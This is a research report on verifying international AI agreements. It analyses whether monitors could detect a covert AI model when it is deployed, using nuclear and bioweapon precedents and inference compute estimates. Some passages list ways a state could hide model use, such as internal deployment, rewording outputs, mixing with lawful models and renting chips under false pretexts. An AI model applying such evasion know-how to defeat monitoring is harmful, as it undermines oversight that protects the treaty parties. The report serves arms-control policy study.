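# Detecting the use of a covert AI model whose training went unseen

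## What would it mean to catch a covert AI model in use instead of in training?

Detecting a covert AI model in use is a problem in AI arms control. States that agree to limit how powerful their AI systems may become will want to check on one another, and the usual proposal is to monitor the hardware on which a state could carry out training, the long computation that produces an AI model. A state that evades this monitoring ends up with a covert model, which is one trained in breach of the agreement, or outside its monitoring, without the other parties knowing. The model is then only a large file, and the state has to run it to get anything out of it. Running it takes chips, electricity and people, and presumably has results, so the other parties may get a second chance to notice. If they are likely to notice at this stage, they can tolerate more gaps in their monitoring of training.

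No agreement of this kind is in force, but researchers have drafted a fair number. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) found eight proposals with enough detail on enforcement to compare.

### Training, inference and chips

A current AI model consists of weights, hundreds of billions or even trillions of numbers that determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output. A training program repeatedly adjusts these numbers against a huge body of data to improve the outputs. Engineers measure this work in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. Training the most powerful models of 2024 took roughly 10^25 FLOP, according to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024).

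Inference means running the finished model to produce outputs. The weights no longer change, and producing one answer takes a tiny fraction of the compute used in training. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs (specialised processors also called AI chips), while a cluster of only a few can run it. The weights of the top openly published models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

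Most chips that run AI models (inference) can also train them, so if a state says it uses its chips only for inference, other states need some way to check. *Summary* (2026), a review of verification methods by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley group that favours a halt to the most advanced AI development, discusses this difficulty. Computing power for both uses is commonly measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip, or about 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision.

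Training and use also overlap more than the definitions suggest. Developers already use models to generate training data for other models, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) raises the possibility that this kind of inference could one day make up most of the cost of training.

### What monitors would check

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. Nobody could keep more than about 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility.

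The chip limit backs up the FLOP limits because anyone who wants to break the ban at a useful pace needs far more chips than the treaty allows them to hold unmonitored. If chips achieve 40 per cent of their rated speed in training, a figure that Scher and Thiergart use as an illustration, sixteen H100s would need about 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and about five years to reach 10^24. A thousand of them would reach 10^24 in a month.

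The same draft leaves inference on existing models lawful. That keeps the treaty tolerable, but it also means that a great many chips would still be running AI legally, and anyone looking for a covert model would have to distinguish it from those lawful uses.

Wasil and colleagues give monitors two things to look for, unauthorised training runs and unauthorised data centres. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) distinguish declared data centres, which a state reports to the others and opens to checks, from undeclared ones. At declared data centres, monitors can use compute accounting, which means adding up the confirmed uses of all known chips and checking whether enough chip time is left over for a violation. Monitors have to search for undeclared data centres, partly with national technical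 means, a state's own monitoring by satellite or signals intelligence, which needs no access to the other side's sites.

Two reports are somewhat optimistic about verifying declared AI activity. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judge that states could verify rules on both development and deployment in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) includes the division of computing power between training and inference among the things states could verify today or in the near future.

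A training run might go unseen because a state hid chips before the agreement took effect, has smuggled them in since, or spread the run over many small sites. The run may also need fewer chips as methods improve. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At those rates, a model that takes 10^25 FLOP today would take 10^24 in about two years at the slow end, or about seven months at the fast end. A treaty that restricted research would presumably slow this decline. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden capacity is the first part of enforcement to fail as the computation needed shrinks. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) counts among the main threats a covert state project with expert security and secret data centres, whose existence the verifiers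 may not suspect.

### The second-chance argument

The hope of catching such a project later depends on four premises:

1. A covert model yields no advantage until the state that holds it uses it.
2. Use on a strategic scale needs a large deployment footprint (the chips, power, sites, people and money that running the model requires), or else it has large effects.
3. Monitors can see the footprint or the effects, and can tell them from lawful activity.
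4. They can do so in time for the other parties to respond before the violation pays off.

If all four are true, a state that hides its training run perfectly gains little, because other states catch it when it uses the model. If any of the four is false for some use that would benefit the state, it can choose that use.

Premise 1 is the safest, because a model can't break codes or design missiles while its weights sit in storage. But a state could train a model, store it, and use it only in a crisis. There would be no use to detect for years, and then the state would gain its advantage in a short burst, so the argument would depend entirely on premise 4.

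Scher and Thiergart come closest to stating the hopeful view of premise 2 in print. In their catalogue of verification methods, they suggest that outsiders could fairly easily estimate how capable a state's deployed AI systems are from their economic impact, from the extent of automation, or by trying the systems out. They expect states to deploy powerful AI widely because the economic benefits could be massive. They concede that systems a state keeps secret and runs only internally are harder to assess, and the methods they suggest for those are hacking, spies, leaks, whistleblowers and interviews.

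Katzke and Futerman (2024) offer some support for premise 3 in *The Manhattan Trap*. They argue that a state project to build superintelligence (AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly every mental task) would look very different from civilian AI and would stand apart from the rest of the economy. Verification, they say, has historically succeeded under exactly those conditions. They do not extend this argument to weaker systems, where they think a state might gain its advantage by spreading AI through its economy.

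These two hopes rest on assumptions that are hard to reconcile. Scher and Thiergart rely on the model being used so widely that its effects are visible. Katzke and Futerman rely on the project being separate enough from everything else that nobody mistakes it for business as usual. A covert model in wide commercial use has visible effects but looks like ordinary business, while one kept in a secret laboratory would look suspicious if anyone saw it. Neither argument covers a state that combines the two approaches, for instance by running the model in an ordinary commercial data centre for a few dozen officials.

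### Five routes to advantage

How the premises fare depends on what the state does with the model. Exploitation, the use of a covert model to gain an advantage over other parties, can take five routes:

- AI research: the state has the model invent training methods, write code and run experiments, and so builds a stronger successor.
- Cyber operations: the model finds and exploits flaws in other countries' software, to steal secrets or to disable systems.
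- Military research and planning: the armed forces use it to design weapons, study an opponent's forces and work out campaigns.
- Economic production: firms and factories put it to work, and the country produces more, or more cheaply, than its rivals.
- Intelligence or persuasion: the security services use it to sift intercepted messages and surveillance data, or to write propaganda in bulk.

The routes differ in how many chips they need and in who encounters the results. Goods have to reach customers. A stolen document reaches only the thief, though the victim may discover the break-in. A better training algorithm can stay within the organization that uses it.

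The simplest check is to open an account with a rival's AI company and test what its products can do. Baker and colleagues point out that such tests would miss large deployments that are not public, such as disinformation farms, cyber attacks and unsafe research and development. Those examples fall under three of the five routes. A customer could not see military planning, the fourth route, either. Testing public products has much promise only for the fifth, economic production, and even there a firm could use the model in its own offices and sell only the results.

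### Doubts about the argument

The most direct published doubt about the second chance also comes from a short passage in Baker and colleagues. After their main proposals, they list fifteen supplementary methods that they consider too limited in scope or too easy to get around to do the job alone. One is open-source intelligence, the study of news reports, social media and other public material. They allow that it could turn up signs of forbidden deployment "through its economic, scientific, or military impacts", but add that these impacts might not be evident until the deployment has already caused harm or given the violator an unfair advantage. This is an objection to premise 4, because monitors could read the signs correctly but too late to prevent the harm or the advantage.

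A footnote raises two further doubts. A violator could concentrate on internal deployment, using the model only inside the organisation that built it, for example to do AI research. The wider effects on society would then come later. That again counts against premise 4. While the delay lasts, it also removes half of premise 2, because outsiders have no large effects to see and can look only for the footprint.

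The footnote's other doubt is about attribution. Baker and colleagues write that it might be hard to determine quickly whether an economic, scientific or military advance came from ordinary processes, from AI that complies with the agreement or from AI that does not. This goes against premise 3. Compliant AI makes attribution especially difficult, because if an agreement leaves existing models in use, surprising results will keep appearing for lawful reasons. A result is then an anomaly only when neither human effort nor permitted AI readily explains it. To judge that, analysts would need a good idea of what skilled users can do with the permitted models.

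These few sentences contain no case study and no estimate of how long a delay would last, and the authors hedge them with "might" and "perhaps". They also concern public sources, while the authors treat national intelligence work, with its informants and intercepted messages, as one of their six main layers of verification, though they call its effectiveness unclear. Still, the delay through internal deployment looks like a serious problem, because a government that has gone to great lengths to train a model in secret would probably keep it in-house anyway.

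Premise 2 also has critics. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to activities that occupy thousands of high-end chips for months, but they admit that a leading model may not need to run at that scale to be dangerous. Barnett considers inference much harder to restrain than training, since monitors would have to track even small clusters. He worries most about models that can automate AI research, which could drive rapid progress through inference alone. Scher adds that chips and data centres are the only ingredient of AI research with a notable physical presence, and that AI systems doing research are considerably harder to detect than human researchers. As AI systems take over the work, there are fewer people who could reveal it by talking, changing jobs or blowing the whistle.

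A few chips are enough to run a model, but premise 2 is about running it enough to shift the balance between states, so Barnett's contrast between many thousands of chips and a few does not settle whether the premise is true. One copy that answers questions for one office is unlikely to shift that balance. In discussing filters on what models may produce, Scher and Thiergart assume that an effective violation would take many queries. Premise 2 depends on how many chips that much use would require on each of the five routes, which is an empirical question.

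Detecting a covert model only once it is in use limits what a response can achieve. Wasil and colleagues want warning before a state has gained "any meaningful unauthorized advantage". Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, is stricter about timing. He argues in *Proving the Negative* (2026) that a regime that notices a forbidden run only after the cheater has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning". Barnett gives the technical reason, which is that ordinary training leaves many copies of the weights on many chips, and nobody knows how to prove to another state that every copy is gone, so a government caught with a covert model could not credibly give it up even if it wanted to.

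But if premise 1 is right, the other parties only need to keep the violator from running the model at a useful scale, even if it is never deleted. They could do this through sanctions, inspectors in the violator's data centres or, in extreme cases, force against the sites. This works only if running the model at a useful scale takes many chips in places that others can find. If a few racks in a basement are enough, the other parties will have no site they can find and shut down, and premise 4 fails along with premise 2, no matter how early they discover the model.

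## When has deployment exposed an arms violation whose production went unseen?

Since the 1970s, nuclear arms control has relied on deployment as a second chance to detect weapons whose production went unseen. A state can build a weapon inside a factory, but it usually has to bring the weapon out before it is of any use, and other states may see it then. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026), an essay on what AI verification can learn from the nuclear field, gives the deployment of forbidden weapons as an example of how a state reveals a breach.

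Among the best-known cases, only the 2018 Salisbury poisoning closely fits the pattern of a secret, banned weapon being revealed by its use. The Soviet missiles in Cuba were discovered after they were deployed, but no treaty banned them. An American satellite photographed the Krasnoyarsk radar while the Soviet Union was still building it, and Russia's 9M729 missile drew attention through its test flights. These cases help explain what makes a weapon visible, but they can't be used to estimate how often cheating is caught, because the record omits violations that nobody discovered.

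### Why SALT I counted launchers

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Interim Agreement of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) on 26 May 1972. It limited launchers, the silos and submarine tubes that hold and fire long-range missiles, but not the number of missiles either side could manufacture. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks*, the two governments agreed not to start building new fixed launchers for intercontinental missiles after 1 July 1972. They also limited missile submarines and their tubes to the number in service or under construction on the day of signature, apart from agreed replacements.

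Under the SALT I Interim Agreement, each side could count the other's launchers. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I Interim Agreement Fact Sheet* (2022), satellites verified the agreement without inspectors on the ground, and each side agreed not to interfere with the other's checks. A silo is a deep concrete shaft that takes months to build, and a missile submarine is built in a known shipyard and has to put to sea. But a finished missile can leave its factory in a closed railway wagon and sit in any large shed. The Los Angeles Times, in *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*, described the same problem with small anti-missile interceptors, since without visiting factories and stores, nobody could know how many a state had built but not deployed.

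The method made sense because a missile is of little use without a launcher. A state could stockpile spare missiles in secret, but it would have few chances to reload its silos in a nuclear war that lasted hours. Limiting a state's launchers therefore came close to limiting the missiles it could fire.

However, the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* points out that the agreement did not address warhead numbers, so both sides could enlarge their forces by putting several warheads on each missile. The method also depended on launchers that stayed in one place and had only one purpose. By the time of the Los Angeles Times report, in the 1980s, intercontinental missiles were becoming mobile and harder to count. Cruise missiles were a worse problem, because one with a conventional warhead and a range of 300 miles looked the same in satellite images as one that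 could carry a nuclear warhead 3,000 miles.

### Cuba, 1962

In the summer of 1962, the Soviet Union began shipping nuclear missiles to Cuba, hoping to present Washington with a fait accompli. Keeley (2022) recounts that American intelligence did not detect the intention to send the missiles, or their preparation, loading, transport or unloading.

The first medium-range missiles reached the port of Mariel on 15 September, according to *The Cuban Missile*, a CIA account. Recognisable equipment arrived near San Cristóbal, in western Cuba, two or three days later. American analysts found it only on 15 October, on film taken by a U-2 spy plane the day before. The CIA's memorandum of 16 October, reproduced in Alpha History's *Probable Soviet MRBM sites in Cuba*, lists 14 large tents, 15 smaller ones and 75 vehicles in photographs of the first site.

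Decisions in Washington caused most of that month's delay. The evidence was in the open for four weeks, but nobody flew over it. *The "Photo Gap" that Delayed Discovery of Missiles* (Holland, 2005) reconstructs the delay from declassified records. At a meeting on 10 September, senior officials who feared losing a U-2 to Cuba's new anti-aircraft missiles replaced a long flight over the island with four cautious ones, two over international waters and two passing briefly over central and eastern Cuba. The CIA also cancelled any flight when forecast cloud cover exceeded 25 per cent, and it was hurricane season. An official estimate of 19 September reaffirmed the view that Moscow would not take such a risk.

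Reports from people in Cuba helped to end the gap. Keeley credits them with prompting the 14 October flight, but Holland considers the usual account of this success too favourable, because the White House deeply distrusted the CIA at the time.

The Soviets were also careless. Heitchue (2022) writes that their soldiers made no attempt to hide the missile sites from the air because they followed the standard procedure used at home, which involved no camouflage. They learned quickly once the crisis began, and by late October their canvas covers and natural concealment were becoming more effective, according to CIA documents in the National Security Archive's *Cuban Missile Crisis 1962* (2022). With better concealment from the start, the missiles might well have stayed secret until they were ready to fire.

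The same documents show how much analysts could infer from support equipment. They had seen none of the longer-range missiles intended for a site at Guanajay, but they had identified oxidiser trailers and what looked like fuel transporters. The missiles never reached Cuba, so the equipment revealed the planned deployment before any of them could arrive. Analysts also saw bunkers being built for nuclear warheads, but during the crisis they never found out where the warheads were, even though many were already on the island. A warhead is much smaller than a missile and needs no trench, tent or launch pad of its own until it is fitted to one.

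### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

A very large object can also escape notice for a long time. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which restricted defences against nuclear missiles, allowed a state to build early-warning radars only on the edge of its territory, facing outward. A big radar deep inland could guide interceptors to their targets, which was the kind of defence the treaty was meant to prevent.

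In July 1983 an American satellite photographed such a radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, during what the Heritage Foundation's *Soviet SALT Cheating* (1983) called a routine sweep. The radar consisted of two ten-storey buildings almost 3,000 miles from the Soviet Union's north-eastern border, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*. It had been under construction for several years. An earlier Los Angeles Times report attributed the late discovery to cloud and the long northern nights, and said American analysts expected the radar to begin operating in 1987. Washington therefore had about four years' warning, even though it had missed the first years of construction.

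Moscow replied that the radar was for tracking objects in space. The treaty's rule concerned where the radar stood and which way it faced, and a photograph could establish both, even though it could not show how operators would use the radar once it was running. In an internal note of 24 December 1986, which George Washington University has published, the Soviet official Vitaly Katayev conceded that the radar contradicted the treaty because its antenna faced into the country. The foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, publicly admitted the violation in October 1989, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*.

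The radar is therefore only a loose example of deployment revealing hidden production. A radar this large is built where it will operate, so there was no separate production stage to hide. It was exposed before it was used, in good part because negotiators had based the rule on something visible in photographs.

### The 9M729 missile

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. It originally provided for verification by inspections and national technical means, but the inspections ended in May 2001. The U.S. State Department (2019) assesses that Russia began secretly developing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, probably by the mid-2000s.

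According to the United States, Russia used an exception in the treaty to disguise its tests of the 9M729 missile. The treaty let a state test a ship- or air-launched missile to any distance from a fixed launcher on land. Russia flew the 9M729 well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then flew the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Each kind of test could pass as lawful, so an observer had to know that both used the same missile to see that Russia now had a mobile weapon of forbidden range. The tests took place at Kapustin Yar, where Russia was also testing a similar cruise missile that the treaty allowed.

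It is fairly clear from the dates that flight tests, rather than deployment, exposed the missile. Testing began as early as 2008, and by the end of 2011 the Obama administration had concluded that there was a compliance concern, according to Gordon (2014), in *US Says Russia Violated Arms Treaty*. American officials raised it with Russia in May 2013 and formally accused Russia of a violation in July 2014. It was still unclear then whether Russia had put any of the missiles into service, the Los Angeles Times reported in *U.S. accuses Russia of violating 1987 treaty on nuclear missiles* (2014). Their deployment was not reported until February 2017, as Atlas and Tennis (2017) describe in *Russia Advances Banned Cruise Missile*.

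The United States has never said publicly how it found out about the violation. According to the State Department, Russian officials kept demanding more information during five years of talks to try to learn how. American officials gave them the coordinates of the tests, the names of the companies involved and Russia's internal designation for the launcher's chassis. A satellite photograph is unlikely to reveal that designation, so the evidence probably also included intercepted messages or information from human sources.

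Russia continued to deny the charge. At a briefing in January 2019, its officers said the missile had a range of 480 kilometres, and the head of its rocket forces said that every surface-to-surface missile test at the site between 2008 and 2014 had stayed within the limit, apart from tests of intercontinental missiles. *Moscow shows the 9M729 missile* (2019), published on the independent analyst's site Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, called this a very strong statement and argued that Washington should now say explicitly where the statement was wrong. Outsiders could not resolve the dispute because it depended on which missile had flown from the fixed launcher, and the evidence for that was secret. NATO's members backed the American finding, but early warning from the tests had not stopped Russia from fielding several battalions by the end of 2018.

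### The Soviet biological weapons programme

Biological weapons have almost none of the features that exposed the missiles and the radar. Leitenberg (2014) writes in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that the Soviet leadership approved a huge expansion of its biological weapons work at the end of 1971. A few months later it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which made the programme illegal when it took effect in March 1975. Britain had wanted the convention to include on-site verification, but the American and Soviet negotiators took it out.

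The programme had 40 to 50 sites and about 65,000 staff, according to Smithson's *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*. Many of the plants also made ordinary medicines and veterinary products, which gave them a civilian reason to exist. At Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, one building held ten four-storey fermenters and could make 300 tonnes of anthrax in ten months. The site's bunkers could be identified from above, but the outsides of its buildings gave no sign of the factory inside. Even the open-air test site, an island in the Aral Sea, was hard to judge. American analysts had overhead pictures of it from 1957, but a 1965 report did not classify it as a biological test site, partly because the test grids looked too small. A 1986 report still called it a "candidate".

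An accident came closest to exposing a violation through its effects. In April 1979 workers at a military plant in Sverdlovsk failed to replace a filter, and dried anthrax escaped and killed dozens of people downwind. By March 1980 American intelligence had accounts from four Soviet informants, the most important of them a doctor whose colleagues had treated patients with symptoms that did not fit the official story of contaminated meat. The United States publicly questioned that story in 1982, but Moscow kept to it. The deaths were strong evidence of a military release but revealed very little about the size of the programme. American estimates during the 1980s were right in several respects, though Doug MacEachin, the CIA's head of arms control, thought they often went beyond the evidence.

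Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the programme's institutes, settled the matter when he defected to Britain in October 1989, more than 14 years after the programme had become illegal. Mikhail Gorbachev still denied the programme's existence to American and British leaders, and Russia admitted it only in 1992, under Boris Yeltsin. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) traces the available information to scientists and administrators from the programme's civilian branch, some of whom defected while others spoke out after the Soviet Union had dissolved.

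Historians disagree about how far the Soviet Union deployed these weapons. Leitenberg describes spray systems for medium bombers, but found no evidence of a biological warhead for intercontinental missiles. He also describes at least seven or eight standby plants that together could have begun making thousands of tonnes of agent within a year of an order to prepare for war. Smithson, who relies heavily on the later defector Ken Alibek, reports a 1988 decision to put smallpox and plague on a long-range missile. *Mysteries of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (Wellerstein, 2012) reports that Leitenberg considers that story untrue because work on such a warhead came to nothing. If deployment on that scale happened, it left too little evidence to settle the disagreement.

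Smithson's other case, Iraq, shows that even issuing biological weapons to forces in the field may reveal little. Before the Gulf War of January 1991, Iraq filled 157 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents and hid them in places including a canal and a railway tunnel. United Nations inspectors, whom Smithson credits with uncovering the programme, did not get Iraq to admit producing the agents until 1995.

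### Salisbury, 2018

On 4 March 2018 Sergei Skripal, a former Russian military intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, collapsed with his daughter Yulia on a bench in Salisbury, in southern England. On 12 March Theresa May, the prime minister, told Parliament that the government's defence laboratory at Porton Down had identified the poison as a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists developed late in the Cold War. A month later the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, confirmed the identification.

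Less than six months before the attack, the OPCW had announced that Russia had destroyed its entire declared stockpile of chemical weapons, nearly 40,000 tonnes. Russia had never declared any Novichok. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 bans only the use of chemical weapons, but the convention also bans possession, so the poisoning was also evidence that someone had made or kept a nerve agent without the inspectors' knowledge. This would have been easy to miss, because making enough to fill a perfume bottle takes only a laboratory.

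The attack exposed the weapon in eight days, but chemical analysis did not show who was responsible. In April 2018 the head of Porton Down said its scientists had not established where the agent came from. The British government blamed Russia based on other intelligence, and police later charged men whom Britain identified as Russian military intelligence officers. Russia has always denied involvement.

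An earlier leak also helped the laboratory. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist from the Soviet programme, revealed its existence in 1992 and later published the structures of several agents. Without these disclosures, British chemists might have recognised an unfamiliar nerve agent but would have had much less reason to link it to a Soviet laboratory.

### Which of these features a covert model shares

Four features explain most of the difference between the cases: a large fixed object, testing in the open, a need for many units, and an effect that identifies its source. The last row of the table applies them to a covert AI model.

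| Case | Large fixed object | Testing in the open | Many units needed | Effect that identifies its source | What exposed it, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I launchers | Yes: silos and submarines | Yes: missile flights | Yes | No | Satellites could count them (no violation) |
| Missiles in Cuba | Partly: launch sites set up within weeks | Not needed in Cuba | Yes: dozens of missiles | No | Reports from the island and a U-2 flight, a month after arrival |
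| Krasnoyarsk radar | Yes | No | No | No | A satellite, several years into construction |
| 9M729 | No | Yes, under cover of lawful tests | Yes: battalions | No | Flight tests, about three years after they began |
| Soviet biological weapons | Plants that looked civilian | At one remote island | Large stocks, which could wait for a war | Partly: the Sverdlovsk deaths | A defector, 14 years after the treaty took effect |
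| Salisbury nerve agent | No | No | No | Yes for the agent, less so for its maker | Use, within eight days |
| Covert AI model | Only the data centre that runs it | No | Many chips for heavy use, but copies of the weights cost almost nothing | Rarely | |

A covert model differs from a missile most in how it is tested. Russia had to fly the 9M729 hundreds of kilometres to test it, and other states could watch. Developers can test a model on their own computers, with no sign outside the building. The main exception would be testing the model against a live opponent, such as by breaking into a foreign network, though a state could rehearse much of that on a copy of the network.

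A covert model's output is harder to identify than a nerve agent in a blood sample, because a person or a permitted model might also have written the same text, computer code or plans. Officials can reword the output before anyone outside sees it. They can also avoid acting on results that would look suspicious, as wartime codebreakers did to protect their secret. Investigators in Salisbury could compare the poison with a known family of chemicals, but investigators looking for a covert model would have no sample of its output for comparison if nobody outside the project has seen the model.

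The two physical features are more promising for monitors, although they belong to the hardware and not to the model. The weights are harder to find than the warheads in Cuba, and a state can replace a lost copy immediately. Chips are the equivalent of launchers, and Daley counts data centres and their power supplies as visible infrastructure. But a data centre has thousands of possible uses, whereas a silo has one, so a photograph of a data centre, like one of Stepnogorsk, would reveal little about what happens inside.

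States could get around some of this as the ABM Treaty did, by banning something outsiders can check. The draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues does this by limiting unmonitored chips. If monitors found a large hidden data centre, it would be a violation whatever model it ran, just as the radar's position was a violation whatever Moscow meant to track with it. But the rule would do nothing about a covert model running among lawful ones in a declared data centre. It would also share SALT I's weakness over warheads, because it counts chips without limiting how much useful work a state gets out of each one.

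On balance, a covert model most resembles the Soviet biological weapons programme, which was hidden indoors in civilian-looking buildings and is the least encouraging of these precedents. Tens of thousands of people worked in that programme, yet no senior insider reached the West until 1989. A covert AI project might need far fewer people. But the comparison is too pessimistic in one respect. The Soviet Union could leave its standby plants idle until a war, while a state that wants better research or intelligence from its model has to keep running it, perhaps for years, on hardware that other states may find.

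## How much computing does it take to gain an advantage from a covert model?

A covert model occupies chips for as long as it runs. How many it needs depends mainly on how much text it has to process.

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, a model uses its active parameters, the weights that take part in that step, in one multiplication and one addition each. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, therefore counts two operations per active parameter per token. Dividing the chips' working speed by this cost gives the output:

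tokens per second = chips × operations per second × utilisation ÷ (2 × active parameters)

Utilisation is the fraction of their rated speed that the chips reach in practice.

Suppose a state has 10,000 H100-equivalents, with a combined rated speed of 10^19 operations per second, and runs them at 20 per cent utilisation. A model with 100 billion active parameters needs 2 × 10^11 operations per token, so the state gets about 10 million tokens per second. That is enough to run 200,000 copies of the model as agents, each working on its own task and writing 50 tokens per second. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario AI 2027, treats 230 tokens per second as about 20 times the speed of human thought. By that measure, each agent would think about four times as fast as a person.

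Running all 10,000 chips would take a modest amount of power, about 14 megawatts, which is roughly the average draw of 11,000 American homes. This estimate uses the assumptions in Berg and Ho (2025), *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, that a server with eight H100s draws 10,200 watts and that cooling and other overheads add a tenth, which works out to 1.4 kilowatts per chip. Newer chips need less power for the same computing, and Dean puts the figure for 2026 at 700 watts per H100-equivalent, which would halve the total.

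### What the formula leaves out

Utilisation is the least certain number in this example. Two published results are close to 20 per cent. The SGLang Team's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism on 96 H100 GPUs* (2025) reports 22,300 output tokens per second from every eight H100s, using the team's open-source software for running models. The model was DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model with 37 billion active parameters, so the chips were working at about 20 per cent of their rated 16-bit speed. The figure excludes the separate machines that read the prompts, so a complete system would produce fewer output tokens per chip. vLLM, a similar software project, reports 2,200 tokens per second per chip for DeepSeek on the H200, a later Nvidia chip, or about 16 per cent utilisation.

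Memory is a large part of why chips fall so far short of their rated speed. A chip has to fetch a weight from memory before it can compute with it. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations per second but can fetch only 3.3 × 10^12 bytes per second, so operators try to fetch each weight once and use it for many users' tokens at once. By Erdil's equations, a dense model (one that uses all its weights for every token) needs about 300 simultaneous requests at 16-bit precision before arithmetic, rather than memory, limits its speed. With a single user, three H100s running a dense model of 100 billion parameters would generate about 50 tokens per second, although their arithmetic would allow 15,000.

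The formula therefore overstates output, especially for small users. A ministry that ran the model for a few dozen officials would leave nearly all of its chips' capacity unused, but it would need very few chips. A project with thousands of agents can use its chips as fully as any company can.

The formula also counts only the active parameters, but the chips have to hold all of them. DeepSeek's model has 671 billion parameters in total, which leaves little memory on an H100 for serving users. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100*, *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200* and *Running DeepSeek R1 on B300* report the same test on three Nvidia chips, using R1, a sister model of DeepSeek-V3 with the same number of parameters. In the test, the model reads about eight tokens for every one it writes, and the rates in the table count both. The last column assumes that one token in nine is output.

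| Chip | Tokens per second per chip when each user gets 50 | Highest rate measured | Agents that 10,000 chips could run at 50 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 74 | 1,376 | about 1,600 |
| H200 | 982 | 2,965 | about 22,000 |
| B300 | 1,779 | 15,868 | about 40,000 |

The H100 and H200 have the same rated speed for arithmetic, but the H200 has more and faster memory. In the best result for each chip, the H200 handled 13 times as many tokens as the H100, though some of that difference may come from software because the two results used different setups. Even so, H100-equivalents are a poor measure of how many agents a state can run.

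None of the three chips comes near 200,000 agents, even though DeepSeek's model has fewer active parameters than the one in the example. The example is more realistic for a dense model. Erdil calculates that eight H100s could serve Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model stored at 8-bit precision, to 58 users at 61 tokens per second each, if a small model drafts tokens for the large one to check. That is 36 per cent of the chips' rated 16-bit speed. A state can also run its agents slowly when nobody is waiting for the results, such as when they read intercepted messages overnight. Ten million tokens per second would support a million agents at 10 tokens per second each.

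Long inputs reduce output further. A model stores a separate record of each conversation and reads it to generate every new token, while all conversations share the same weights. In Dean's example of a model with 10 trillion parameters on a future inference chip, the weights take up 5 terabytes and the records of 440 conversations of 20,000 tokens each take up another 11 terabytes. Erdil's formula, applied to the dimensions of Dean's model, implies that using the records adds only 5 per cent to the arithmetic at that length. At 400,000 tokens, it doubles the arithmetic and so halves the output.

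Lower precision, by contrast, reduces the need for chips, because an H100 can do twice as many operations per second at 8 bits as at 16. The measured 20 per cent already includes some of this gain, since DeepSeek's models run largely at 8-bit precision. Distillation and other ways to make inference more efficient could reduce the need for chips much more.

### The training cluster can run the model

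Training takes many more chips than the example above. Dean projected that the leading company's training between October 2024 and May 2025 would take 10^27 operations. A run of that size would need about 290,000 H100-equivalents and 400 megawatts if it lasted 100 days at 40 per cent utilisation, as Berg and Ho assume for very large runs.

When the training run ends, those chips could run about 5.8 million of the agents in the worked example, in the same buildings and on the same power supply. That number is on the high side, both because of the memory limits and because a model from a run this large might well have a trillion active parameters instead of 100 billion, which would cut the number of agents to 580,000. Even then, the state would have far more agents than it has senior officials, hackers or weapons designers.

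A smaller training run leaves a smaller but still useful cluster. At 10^25 operations, the scale of the leading models of 2024, a 100-day run needs about 2,900 chips, which could then run 58,000 agents of the same kind.

This weakens the most natural version of the second-chance argument, in which monitors notice a state building the capacity to use its model. A state that trained the model on its own chips already has that capacity. A buildout for inference would be a sign only if the training chips were no longer available or were too few:

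- The state rented the chips under a false pretext, and the lease ended.
- It diverted them from declared data centres and dispersed them again before anyone missed them.
- It trained slowly on a small cluster and now wants more copies than the cluster can run. A run of 10^27 operations spread over two years, for example, needs only about 40,000 chips, enough for some 800,000 of the 100-billion-parameter agents.

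A state might also want different chips to run the model than it used to train it. In the ChinaTalk interview *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, Lennart Heim of RAND says that high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside an AI processor, matters more for deployment than for training. SemiAnalysis's results for the H100 and H200 are consistent with this. A state that had trained on chips with little memory could get much more out of its model by replacing them, but the purchases might attract attention. It could also keep the old chips and accept the poorer performance.

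The state may not want to use all its chips to run agents either. Heim describes how leading AI companies have to divide their computing between research and deployment, and a covert project that wanted to train a successor model would have to do the same. It could add chips, at some risk of exposure, or run fewer agents.

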